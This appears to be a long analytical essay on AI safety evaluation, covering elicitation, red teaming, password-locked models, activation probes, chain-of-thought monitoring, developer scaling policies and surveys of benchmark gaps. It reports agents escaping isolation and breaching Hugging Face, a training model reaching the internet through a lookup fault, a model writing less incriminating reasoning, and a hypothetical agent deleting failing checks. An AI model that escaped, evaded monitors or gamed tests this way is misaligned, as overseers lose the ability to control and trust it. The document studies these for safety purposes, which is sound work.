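Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one run and succeed on the next. In best-of-N sampling, the tester collects N replies and keeps the best one according to some scoring rule. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model solves a task in 5% of single attempts, its chance of at least one success is about 64% in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20) and over 99% in 100. The single-attempt rate would therefore greatly understate the chance of success for an attacker with a modest budget.

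The calculation assumes that somebody can recognise a successful reply. A stolen password can be tested by trying to log in, but a novice may be unable to tell a working laboratory protocol from a faulty one. If the novice picks one of the 20 replies at random, the chance of getting a good one is back to 5%.

Success rates for each task can show how much an attacker would gain from repeated attempts, but an average score across tasks can't. Suppose a model scores 5% on 100 tasks because it always solves five of them and never solves the other 95. Given twenty attempts at each task, it will still solve only those five.

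METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has built an agent that uses sampling in a repeating loop. One component writes a prompt, another generates several candidate solutions, a third picks the most promising, and the last carries it out. The outcome shapes the next prompt, so if the chosen program crashes on an empty folder, the next prompt can include a request to fix the crash. Grey and Segerie attribute most of the improvement to this feedback and less to the choice among candidates.

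#### Tools and longer interactions

A scaffold can reveal abilities that a model has no way to exercise in a chat window. METR has used scaffolds to test whether models could replicate themselves and keep themselves running without human help. In control evaluations, a scaffold shows whether a new tool also gives the model a new way around a safeguard. Each result applies only to the tools supplied, and someone may later build a better scaffold for the same model.

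Some abilities appear only over a long conversation. In Google DeepMind's "Hidden Agenda" test, people talk to a chatbot that is supposedly there to help them learn about interesting topics. The testers have secretly instructed it to get each person to do something, such as click a suspicious link or hand over an email address. Testers would learn little about this kind of manipulation from a single reply, because the chatbot may first have to win the person's trust.

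#### Red teaming

A red team usually starts by asking for something the model should refuse. If the direct request fails, the team might rephrase it, hide it in a story, split it into harmless-looking parts or approach it gradually over many messages. A prompt that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak. Grey and Segerie also count more invasive methods as red teaming, including special training of the model under attack.

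Developers now automate part of this work. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier test periods, then ran new rounds with automated attackers. The new rounds may reveal jailbreaks that earlier testing missed, but if a round reveals none, the attackers may have been weak.

One way to judge a red team is to compare it with outsiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan to improve the company's internal red team until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants combined in the company's established bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report faults. This standard is demanding, but it leaves out attackers who do not report what they find.

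#### Fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, unlike prompting or providing tools, changes the model itself. Testers adjust its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it imitates examples of good performance. This can bring out abilities that no prompt has revealed.

Grey and Segerie describe an experiment in which Greenblatt and Roger trained "password-locked" models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it didn't. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations could then restore more than 90% of the hidden performance without the password. Since a few examples are rarely enough to teach a difficult skill from scratch, this suggests that the fine-tuning mostly unlocked an ability the models already had.

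Fine-tuning needs at least some examples of the target behaviour, which may be hard to get for a task that no human can do well. Training by trial and error doesn't need examples, but the model may learn nothing if its early attempts all fail. Fine-tuning also doesn't show what the model could do with better tools, so Grey and Segerie recommend combining it with prompting and scaffolds.

#### How thoroughly developers elicit

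Evaluations have sometimes omitted even basic methods. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its safety policy and acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked best-of-N sampling or step-by-step prompting. It judged it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated capabilities as a result. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

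METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, but only seven include an intention to elicit the model's full capabilities. Magic and xAI set thresholds without including this intention. The omission is serious because a developer can make a model appear to fall below almost any threshold by testing it badly.

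### Looking inside the network

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces lists of numbers called activations, which may contain information that does not appear in the output. Researchers can look for this information in several ways, each of which depends on assumptions that anyone making a safety case would have to defend.

#### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that detects a chosen property. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without the property, run the model on them and record its activations. They then fit a set of weights w and a constant b so that the score below is high for one group and low for the other:

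score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Researchers can then calculate the score for new text as the model runs, with little extra computation.

Roger and colleagues built "coup probes" in 2023 from invented examples of an AI trying to take over. Grey and Segerie report that the probes still worked when the text was reworded or translated, so they detected more than particular words. But a model can represent a takeover because it is summarising a novel about one. To use the probes as evidence of intent, their developers would have to show that they distinguish planning a takeover from reading about one.

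They would also have to assume that the model can't rearrange its activations to fool the probe. Grey and Segerie think this assumption may fail for systems far more capable than humans, but add that such manipulation would be extremely difficult.

#### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, researchers must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder helps them find candidates. It is a second neural network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time:

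h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Each d is a pattern, or feature, and each f is its strength. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strong and name the feature, for example "flattery". They found features related to deception, sycophancy and bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

Some researchers hope to list every important feature in a model, an aim known as enumerative safety. A developer who relies on such a list must assume that the feature names remain accurate outside the passages examined and that the dictionary includes the dangerous concepts. The reconstruction is also only approximate, and whatever it leaves out could be relevant to safety. In a 2025 audit, features helped expose a hidden objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but Grey and Segerie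 call these results preliminary.

#### Representation engineering and circuit analysis

Representation engineering compares a model's activations under contrasting conditions. Researchers might run the model with instructions to be honest and again with instructions to lie, then treat the average difference in activations as a direction for honesty. They can measure how far new activations lie along this direction, and can also push activations along it to see whether the answers change.

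The push provides some evidence of cause and effect, which a probe alone does not. If the answers become more truthful, the direction probably affects honesty in some way. It may also affect other things, such as caution or tone. A strong push can also put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use.

Circuit analysis is a more detailed method in which researchers trace how particular parts of the network pass information to one another to produce an output. They can disable a part to check that it matters. A good circuit explains how the model reached its answer on the inputs studied. To support a broader safety claim, researchers must also show that the same circuit operates on other inputs and that no other route through the network leads to the same harmful behaviour.

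#### Probes at work in 2026

OpenAI now uses activation probes as the first layer of a system for supervising its own models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then review the supervised model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person needs to intervene.

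OpenAI tested the monitoring system on records of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. In September, the system also caught a live breach, in which a model in training exploited a fault in the network's address lookup to reach the internet. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

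The September case is better evidence than the replay. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after the July incident, so its engineers already knew what kind of escape to look for, and the agents in a recording can't change their behaviour to avoid a new monitor. Neither case shows how much the probes contributed, because the alert could have depended on another layer. The rate of false alarms also matters, since a monitor that flagged everything would have passed both tests.

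The computing power these systems need may limit how widely developers adopt them. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the overhead of OpenAI's new token-level monitoring at roughly 20% of computing power. OpenAI has made this monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

A coding agent might write "these checks keep failing, so I'll delete them" in its chain of thought and then present a program that appears to pass. A reviewer could miss the deletion by looking only at the final program, but would find it in the chain of thought. Monitoring the chain of thought also takes fewer resources than analysing activations and is easier to understand, because a person or another model can read it.

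Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the text reflects the reasoning behind the model's actions. A model may be able to complete an easy task without writing out a plan, or it may omit the incriminating part. A stated plan to cheat is therefore fairly strong evidence, much stronger than an innocent-looking chain of thought. Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers called this form of monitoring valuable but "fragile" in a paper they co-authored in 2025, according to Gizmodo.

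In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In the system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

A drop in incriminating text doesn't by itself show that a model is hiding misconduct, because the model may be misbehaving less. The evasion tests described earlier are more worrying because the testers had asked the model to misbehave, and the monitor still missed some of the misconduct.

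OpenAI found no sign of steganography, the hiding of reasoning inside ordinary text about something else. It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning, since a complicated plan would still have to appear openly. That inference depends on OpenAI's ability to detect hidden messages, and a skilfully hidden one would go unnoticed. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

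Changes in how developers build models could make the problem worse. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that runs information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between written words. Safety experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried less about the legibility of Astra's own reasoning than that other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

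### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

| Evidence | What testers examine | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Replies and actions | Abilities that the test failed to bring out; the reasons for good behaviour |
| Written reasoning | The chain of thought | Reasoning that the model did not write down, or wrote to suit a reader |
| Internal states | Activations and the links between them | Concepts that researchers did not look for or labelled wrongly |

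Evaluators rely mostly on behaviour, partly because their access is limited. Outside testers may see only a model's replies, or they may be allowed to record activations but not to change weights. Behaviour is also often sufficient for a capability test. Evaluators who see a model break into a simulated company network don't need to understand its activations to know that it has this ability.

Propensity is harder to establish from behaviour. A model that declines to attack during a test may have no tendency to attack, or it may decline only because it detects the test, and its behaviour would be the same in either case. Evidence from the model's internal states could in principle separate these explanations, but it isn't yet reliable enough. In a correction to an audio version of their chapter *Evaluations*, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that visualising features is currently not very helpful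 and that behavioural approaches remain the best way to evaluate deception.

OpenAI's use of probes fits this assessment. If a monitoring probe raises a false alarm, a reviewer wastes a few minutes on a transcript. A developer who cited a probe that flagged nothing as proof that a model was safe to release would need much stronger evidence that the probe rarely misses anything.

### From a test result to a decision

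Most developers' policies depend on capability thresholds. A threshold describes a dangerous ability and the safeguards a developer should have in place once a model reaches it. METR found that thresholds most commonly covered biological weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research. Nine of the twelve policies in its comparison included conditions for halting deployment, and eight did for halting development.

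#### OpenAI and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Passages reproduced by METR set out two levels. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks for them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had done well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out this level, and it acted before it had a firm result.

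Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August 18, OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant to prepare models for deployment. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many Astra and cyber-related projects were on hold until they met a stricter security standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical on September 1, after further evaluations.

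Astra's release went ahead two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Internally, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of complete transcripts, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it. This evaluation tests propensity, whereas the published thresholds concern capability.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the preliminary Astra findings and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for the company's changes, so it's impossible to say how much the company would have changed because of the tests alone. The September network breach led to another halt without any new capability threshold. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

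#### Anthropic's move away from fixed rules

The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 replaced this approach when it took effect in February 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

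Anthropic commits to delays in two situations, both involving models it defines as "highly capable". The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them. A test result alone no longer triggers a promised delay, because the rule also depends on facts about other companies. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

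The definition of "highly capable" is difficult to test. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI-driven research plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

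No benchmark can settle whether AI caused such an acceleration, because that requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been hard to put into practice. It had a similar difficulty in February, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research. It acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like, and it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage.

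Opinions differ on whether the new policy is weaker. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, prefers honesty about a company's constraints to promises it would not keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the update, points out that Anthropic has always been able to revise its commitments. That is true, but having to withdraw a promise publicly before acting against it is an obstacle that more flexible plans remove.

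#### Legal duties

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those classed as having systemic risk, to evaluate them, including through documented adversarial testing. Companies can sign the accompanying Code of Practice to show compliance. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

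The Code bases these tiers on capabilities and lets developers add propensities. Developers define the tiers themselves, so two companies could set them differently and still follow the same measure. California's Senate Bill 53 similarly requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices align with the Code and the California law.

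On November 30, 2026, OpenAI called on leading developers, including its competitors, to follow a common rule and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports. The first criterion would be whether people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. Developers would need to agree on how to measure that and how much of a decline like Astra's to accept.

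## Which risks and settings have tests

The thresholds in developers' policies mostly concern biological weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research. Few people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a rental contract will encounter these risks, but the chatbot may still mislead them, or serve them worse if they don't write in English. Several groups of researchers have counted the tests for this wider range of harms, and their totals depend heavily on what they chose to count.

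### The model, its users and society

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) classifies evaluations into three layers by how much of an AI system's surroundings they take into account. The idea comes from safety engineering, where engineers used to check each component separately and now also study how components and people interact.

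At the *capability layer*, evaluators examine the AI system itself, mostly its outputs but sometimes also its training data or filters. Despite its name, this layer includes tests of bias and other propensities. A typical example is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, which uses multiple-choice questions about ambiguous situations. A model might read about a young man and an old man, then have to say which of them couldn't work his phone. If the text gives no clue, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the old man is probably relying on a stereotype.

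At the *human interaction layer*, evaluators study people who use the system or see its output. Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments by Sundar and others in which people believed false information more readily when it was presented in a video than in text. A benchmark that checked only factual accuracy would score both versions the same.

The *systemic impact layer* covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. For example, a tester at the capability layer can measure how much energy a model uses. An environmental assessment at the systemic layer would also cover the local power grid, the water that cools the data centre, and the people and wildlife that depend on that water.

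The layers call for different methods, even when the risk is the same:

| Layer | Methods | A question about misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmarks, human annotation, adversarial testing | How often does the model state falsehoods? |
| Human interaction | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of real use | Do people believe them? |
| Systemic impact | Pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations | Do they damage public knowledge or trust in the media? |

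A good result at one layer doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. A chatbot that makes fewer errors than its rival could still mislead more people if its users have stopped checking its answers.

### The survey of more than 200 evaluations

Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations that they and their reviewers knew of by October 10, 2023. Much of the same team then repeated this with a documented search in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations, combining terms for each risk with the names of major models and words such as "audit" and "impact assessment". They also went through developers' technical documents, followed citations, and invited submissions through an online form.

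To be included, a publication had to appear between January 2018 and December 15, 2023, and report results from a generative AI system. It also had to contain an evaluation, which could be a set of inputs with a metric or the application of a method such as red teaming. More than 200 evaluations qualified. The reviewers coded each one by method, layer, type of output and area of risk. They used six areas:

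- Representation and toxicity: for example, an image generator that draws a Christian church whenever someone asks for "a house of worship".
- Misinformation: a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon led news outlets to report one, and the US stock market briefly dipped.
- Information and safety: a model reveals private images from its training data.
- Malicious use: someone uses a model to produce deepfakes cheaply and in bulk.
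- Human autonomy and integrity: a chatbot wins a person's trust and nudges them into unsafe behaviour.
- Socioeconomic and environmental harms: a company underpays the workers who label its training data.

#### Output other than text

The reviewers found only four evaluations of audio output and none of video. In the October version of the survey, 75% of evaluations targeted text. The reviewers found none for video partly because they counted only tests that had been applied to a generative system, and nobody had applied the existing tests for harmful video to one.

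Rauh and colleagues attribute the focus on text to the rapid spread of language models, and see no sign that anyone had judged speech or pictures to be safer. Training recordings probably overrepresent some dialects, for instance, so a model may produce better speech in those dialects. Combining media also creates harms that testing each medium separately would miss. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless under a photograph of a skunk but may be harassment under one of a group of people.

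One easy remedy is to convert the output to text and run a text-based test on the transcript. The transcript loses tone of voice, including sarcasm, and the test would not detect that a model had imitated a real person's voice. The conversion can also add errors. For example, if captioning software tends to describe motorcyclists as men, a test based on its captions will misjudge the gender bias in the original images.

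#### Missing risks

Human autonomy, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harms had the fewest evaluations. The October version listed information and safety harms in place of malicious use among the three least-tested areas. The cut-off dates are only two months apart, so the new search or the coding probably explains more of this difference than any change in the field. I trust the finding that several areas had few tests more than their exact ranking.

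Of the 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity, 23% measured bias by testing whether a model links occupations to one of two genders, for example by assuming that a nurse is a woman. Few examined age, disability, religion or social class.

#### Context of use

Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, report that 85.6% of evaluations in the October version covered the capability layer, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Rauh and colleagues found the same pattern in the larger collection. They suggest that access is part of the reason, because anyone can send prompts to a public model, while its training data and filters are usually private.

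The survey covered only publications in English, and its method section gives no figure for agreement between coders. It describes the field at the end of 2023, before most of the agents covered in earlier sections existed.

### Languages and origins of safety datasets

A safety dataset is a collection of prompts or questions that researchers can use to test a model or train it to be safer. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 17, 2024. They started with 44 they already knew, put the list on a website, and added 51 that other researchers and practitioners suggested. They found the last 49 by following references in the papers on these 95 datasets. Two of the reviewers checked each candidate, and they recorded 23 pieces of information about every dataset they kept.

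The reviewers chose this method because keyword searches returned thousands of irrelevant papers and still missed datasets that never mention "safety". The method probably favours datasets well known among people who follow English-language social media, since the reviewers advertised the website on Twitter and Reddit. The review also leaves out images, audio and computer code, so it can't show whether the gap in non-text tests has closed.

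The language gap is large:

| Language of the dataset | Datasets |
|---|---|
| English only | 113 |
| Chinese only | 10 |
| Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean or French only | 1 each |
| English and at least one other | 16 |

One dataset covers 106 languages, but its makers machine-translated the test cases from English. The other 143 datasets together cover 31 languages. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, explain that translation is a poor substitute for local tests because many harms take different forms in different cultures. A list of American insults translated into Hindi might show that a model refuses to repeat them, but not that it recognises an insult about caste.

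The origins of the datasets are almost as concentrated. Of the 20 organisations that contributed to the most datasets, 16 are in the United States. Of the 144 datasets, 69 had authors only from universities and non-profit organisations, 30 had authors only from companies, and 45 had authors from both.

Few of the prompts come from ordinary use. People, mostly the researchers themselves, wrote about half of the datasets by hand. Of the 102 datasets published since 2023, 21 consist entirely of text generated by language models, most often a version of GPT-3.5. Röttger and colleagues worry that such prompts are tidier than real conversations. They also point out that the growing work on jailbreaks concerns skilled adversaries, who have little in common with vulnerable people who mean no harm.

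An available dataset isn't necessarily used. Röttger and colleagues looked at the release documents for 29 leading models in July 2024 and found results from only 14 open safety datasets. TruthfulQA appeared in eight documents and BBQ in six. Thirteen of the 29 releases reported no safety evaluation.

### Exam questions and the EU's list of risks

The EU's Code of Practice lists model properties that could contribute to systemic risk. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) takes 13 capabilities and nine propensities from that list and counts how many questions in six well-known benchmarks test each one.

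They started from the benchmarks that five large developers mention in their public documents and dropped those that measure only coding or mathematics. They kept five, including BBQ and TruthfulQA, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

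Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and the researchers compared three language models with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts best, with a κ of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so it labelled the full set. A question could receive more than one label. These are some of the totals:

| Property | Questions | Main source or content |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | Factual questions from MMLU |
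| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | BBQ |
| Processing several types of media | 9,502 | Written questions that describe something visual |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 | Exam questions about ethical theories |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 | Nearly all from MMLU |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability | 17 | Nearly all from MMLU |
| Autonomy | 5 | Nearly all from MMLU |
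| Evading human oversight | 0 | |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | |
| Automated AI research | 0 | |

The paper's tables disagree slightly on some totals, but the differences are too small to affect the overall picture.

The zeros are credible for these benchmarks, since a school-style exam is unlikely to test whether a model can hide from its supervisors. But they don't apply to the whole field. METR has tested whether agents can replicate themselves, and AISI has built entire networks for models to attack. Prandi and colleagues list SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both report, among the tests developers use, but did not include it in the six benchmarks they analysed.

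Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies use specialised and often confidential evaluations. They argue that regulators and the public can't rely on evidence outside the standard public record. This is a fair argument about compliance, since a regulator who received only the scores from these six benchmarks would learn almost nothing about cyber attack. But the study doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that nobody has established methods for detecting self-replication or automated AI research.

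The small counts are also less certain than the κ values suggest. A random sample of 597 questions from this collection would probably contain none of the 31 on cyber attack, so agreement on the sample is weak evidence about whether Gemini can recognise such a question.

The high count for harmful use of capabilities in Humanity's Last Exam is also suspect. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions as tests of a tendency towards such use, the same number as tests of hallucination, and 1,855 as tests of unreliable performance. Prandi and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that the exam gives high priority to testing for harmful use. A simpler explanation is that Gemini attached the same three labels to most hard questions.

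### Why a count of tests overstates coverage

Surveys often present their results as a grid of risks against types of output or layers, where a single weak test is enough to fill a cell. Apollo Research (2024) described most existing evaluations as a "spot check" for their area of risk, meaning they provide some evidence but not enough to cover the area.

Prandi and colleagues' totals for the four systemic risks in the Code are an extreme case, with coverage of 88.2% for harmful manipulation and only 0.4% for loss of control. The first percentage is the total number of labels for hallucination, bias, media processing, misalignment and manipulation (171,846) divided by the number of questions. Only 642 of those labels, about 0.4%, are for manipulation, persuasion or deception. A question about the capital of Australia could therefore count towards coverage of manipulation, because a model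 that gets it wrong has stated a falsehood. A question with two of the labels can also count twice.

Loss of control looks poorly covered, and even its small total of 844 labels overstates the coverage. Of these, 813 are for misalignment, and most of those are the questions about ethical theories, which a model could answer correctly while ignoring its user's instructions.

The number of prompts is no better a guide. The smallest dataset in SafetyPrompts has 40 prompts and the largest has 21.5 million, generated from answers to a survey of people's values. HolisticBias, another large dataset, combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptive terms to make 459,800 test cases. The combinations cover many groups of people but add little variety in what happens to them.

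Several tests may share the same weakness. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in SafetyPrompts, 34 took some or all of their content from older ones. If two datasets contain the same flawed questions, similar results on both are not independent confirmation.

Researchers sometimes reuse a test for a purpose its makers did not intend. Winogender and WinoBias originally tested how well software works out whom a pronoun refers to, and whether gender stereotypes affect the result. Developers now use them as general measures of social bias. Researchers then carried the tests' narrow focus on gender and occupation into new tests for image generators, where it became the usual definition of bias.

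A test can fill a cell without measuring the harm. Weidinger and colleagues (2023) cite an audit of stereotype benchmarks that found harmless word pairs, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", listed as stereotypes. To judge coverage, readers need to know how many independent tests each cell contains, which forms of the harm those tests include, and whether anyone has checked that the scores reflect the harm.

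### When a benchmark is the wrong instrument

Some empty cells are plain omissions. The audio cell for representation harms, for example, was empty in 2023 because nobody had published a benchmark that compares a model's speech across dialects, though researchers could build one. An empty cell for effects on society is harder to interpret, because no set of prompts could measure those effects well.

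A benchmark can score only a model's outputs. A chatbot's effect on trust in the news also depends on how many people use it, whether they share its answers, and whether newspapers and fact-checkers correct the errors. The same model could do serious damage in one country and very little in another, so an evaluator would need information about the setting as well as the outputs.

Small effects are also hard to detect. Suppose a chatbot gives one user in 1,000 a lasting false belief. A laboratory study with 500 participants would include half a case on average, so researchers would most likely see nothing unusual. If 500 million people use the chatbot, the same effect reaches 500,000 of them. Researchers are more likely to find it by comparing large populations, although many other things affect what those populations believe.

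*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on experience in transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals to argue that measures must apply to real-world performance. For social effects, this means methods such as pilot releases, economic studies and long-term monitoring. These are slower than benchmarks and harder to repeat, and a developer can't run most of them on an unreleased model.

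Google DeepMind's 2024 report connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, an older problem in technology policy. People understand a technology's effects best once it is widely used, but by then it is much harder to change. Forecasts and small pilots partly address this problem. Weidinger and colleagues also recommend testing at several points in a model's development, because developers can still change the model in response to results they get during training.

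Taken too far, this argument could let a developer excuse any missing benchmark by saying that the harm depends on context. Weidinger and colleagues treat the capability layer as necessary but insufficient, which seems right. A model that frequently invents medical advice is worth fixing before anyone measures how many patients believe it.

### Which gaps have narrowed

Tests of cyber attacks have improved most clearly. Malicious use was among the least tested areas in the survey by Rauh and colleagues, but by 2026 AISI had tested successive models on realistic networks, and OpenAI had used such evaluations to help decide how to release GPT-6 Astra. These improvements don't show that malicious use as a whole is well covered, because the category also includes fraud, harassment and deepfakes, which a harder cyber range doesn't test. Tests of agents have also multiplied, and a review from May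 2026 found 40 safety benchmarks for them.

Weidinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that several leading laboratories had started running human-interaction experiments to study how their systems affect people. This shows that the method is practical, but not what share of evaluations now use it.

The evidence on languages and non-text output is weaker. The May 2026 version of *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) still describes most tests as English-centric and focused on text, but this description is based on earlier literature. Its figure of "more than 200" known evaluations matches the survey by Rauh and colleagues, which stopped in 2023, so it can't show what has happened since.

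Contreras works for Aymara, a company whose software generates tests from a written safety policy and has another model mark the answers. The software supports several languages and can test image generators. Tools like this make it much easier to fill empty cells, but the tests they produce may not be good. The published comparison used 25 prompts for each of ten policies. If a model follows a policy half the time, its score on 25 prompts has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Average scores ranged from 95.7% for misinformation to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. That gap is too wide to dismiss as chance, but it may partly reflect how strict each policy was and how hard its prompts were.

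### The two classifications compared

Sorting tests by layer gives a different picture from sorting them into capability, propensity and control. Some examples from this and earlier sections show where the schemes diverge:

| Test | Layer | Property |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | Capability | Capability |
| AISI's simulation of unrequested supply-chain attacks | Capability | Propensity |
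| OpenAI's tests of whether a model can evade its monitor | Capability | Control |
| Google DeepMind's "Hidden Agenda" conversations | Human interaction | Capability |
| An experiment on whether people rely too much on a chatbot | Human interaction | No clear place |
| A study of AI's effects on jobs | Systemic impact | No clear place |

The layer scheme puts AISI's cyber ranges and its supply-chain simulation in the same class, although the ranges test whether a model can attack when told to and the simulation tests whether it attacks without being asked. A survey by layer could therefore report hundreds of tests at the capability layer without showing that few of them concern what a model does under weak supervision.

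The other scheme has no natural category for harm that needs neither a dangerous skill nor a bad tendency. A chatbot might give good answers and accurately report its uncertainty, yet people could rely on it so much that they miss its occasional errors. A useful, well-behaved model could also put many people out of work. Tests of capability, propensity and control might find no problem in either case.

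Filters against human misuse fit awkwardly into the scheme of capability, propensity and control, but in the layer scheme, Weidinger and colleagues include them among the technical components at the capability layer. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) also treats safeguards as components to test separately, but its main distinction is between components and the complete system. In its example, a car's software may recognise objects well enough for parking, but the car is unsafe if it can't steer precisely or avoid obstacles.

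According to Prandi and colleagues, the EU Code combines parts of both approaches. It considers capabilities and propensities together with *affordances*, the possibilities created by how people can access and use a model. The same model has different affordances in a chat window and in a program connected to a bank account. Prandi and colleagues mapped benchmark questions only to capabilities and propensities. Affordances depend on the product and its users, so the questions alone could not have shown whether anyone had tested affordances.

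## How safety benchmarks are built: audits of hundreds of tests

Two audits examined how benchmarks are designed. Yu and colleagues (January 2026, since revised) coded 210 AI safety benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) coded 445 benchmarks for language models in general, about 36 of them on alignment. Both audits found that many benchmarks report a precise-looking score with little evidence of how reliable it is or what it implies outside the test.

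### How the 210 benchmarks were chosen and coded

Yu and colleagues searched a preprint library and the proceedings of the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness. They looked for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "adversarial". They then coded the papers in batches until they reached *saturation*, the point at which further batches add no new patterns. No new patterns appeared after the first 160 benchmarks, and the team stopped at 210.

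Saturation comes from interview research, where reaching it means a researcher has probably heard every kind of answer. Estimating what proportion of people would give each kind requires a random or complete sample, so the percentages in this audit describe the 210 benchmarks better than they describe the field.

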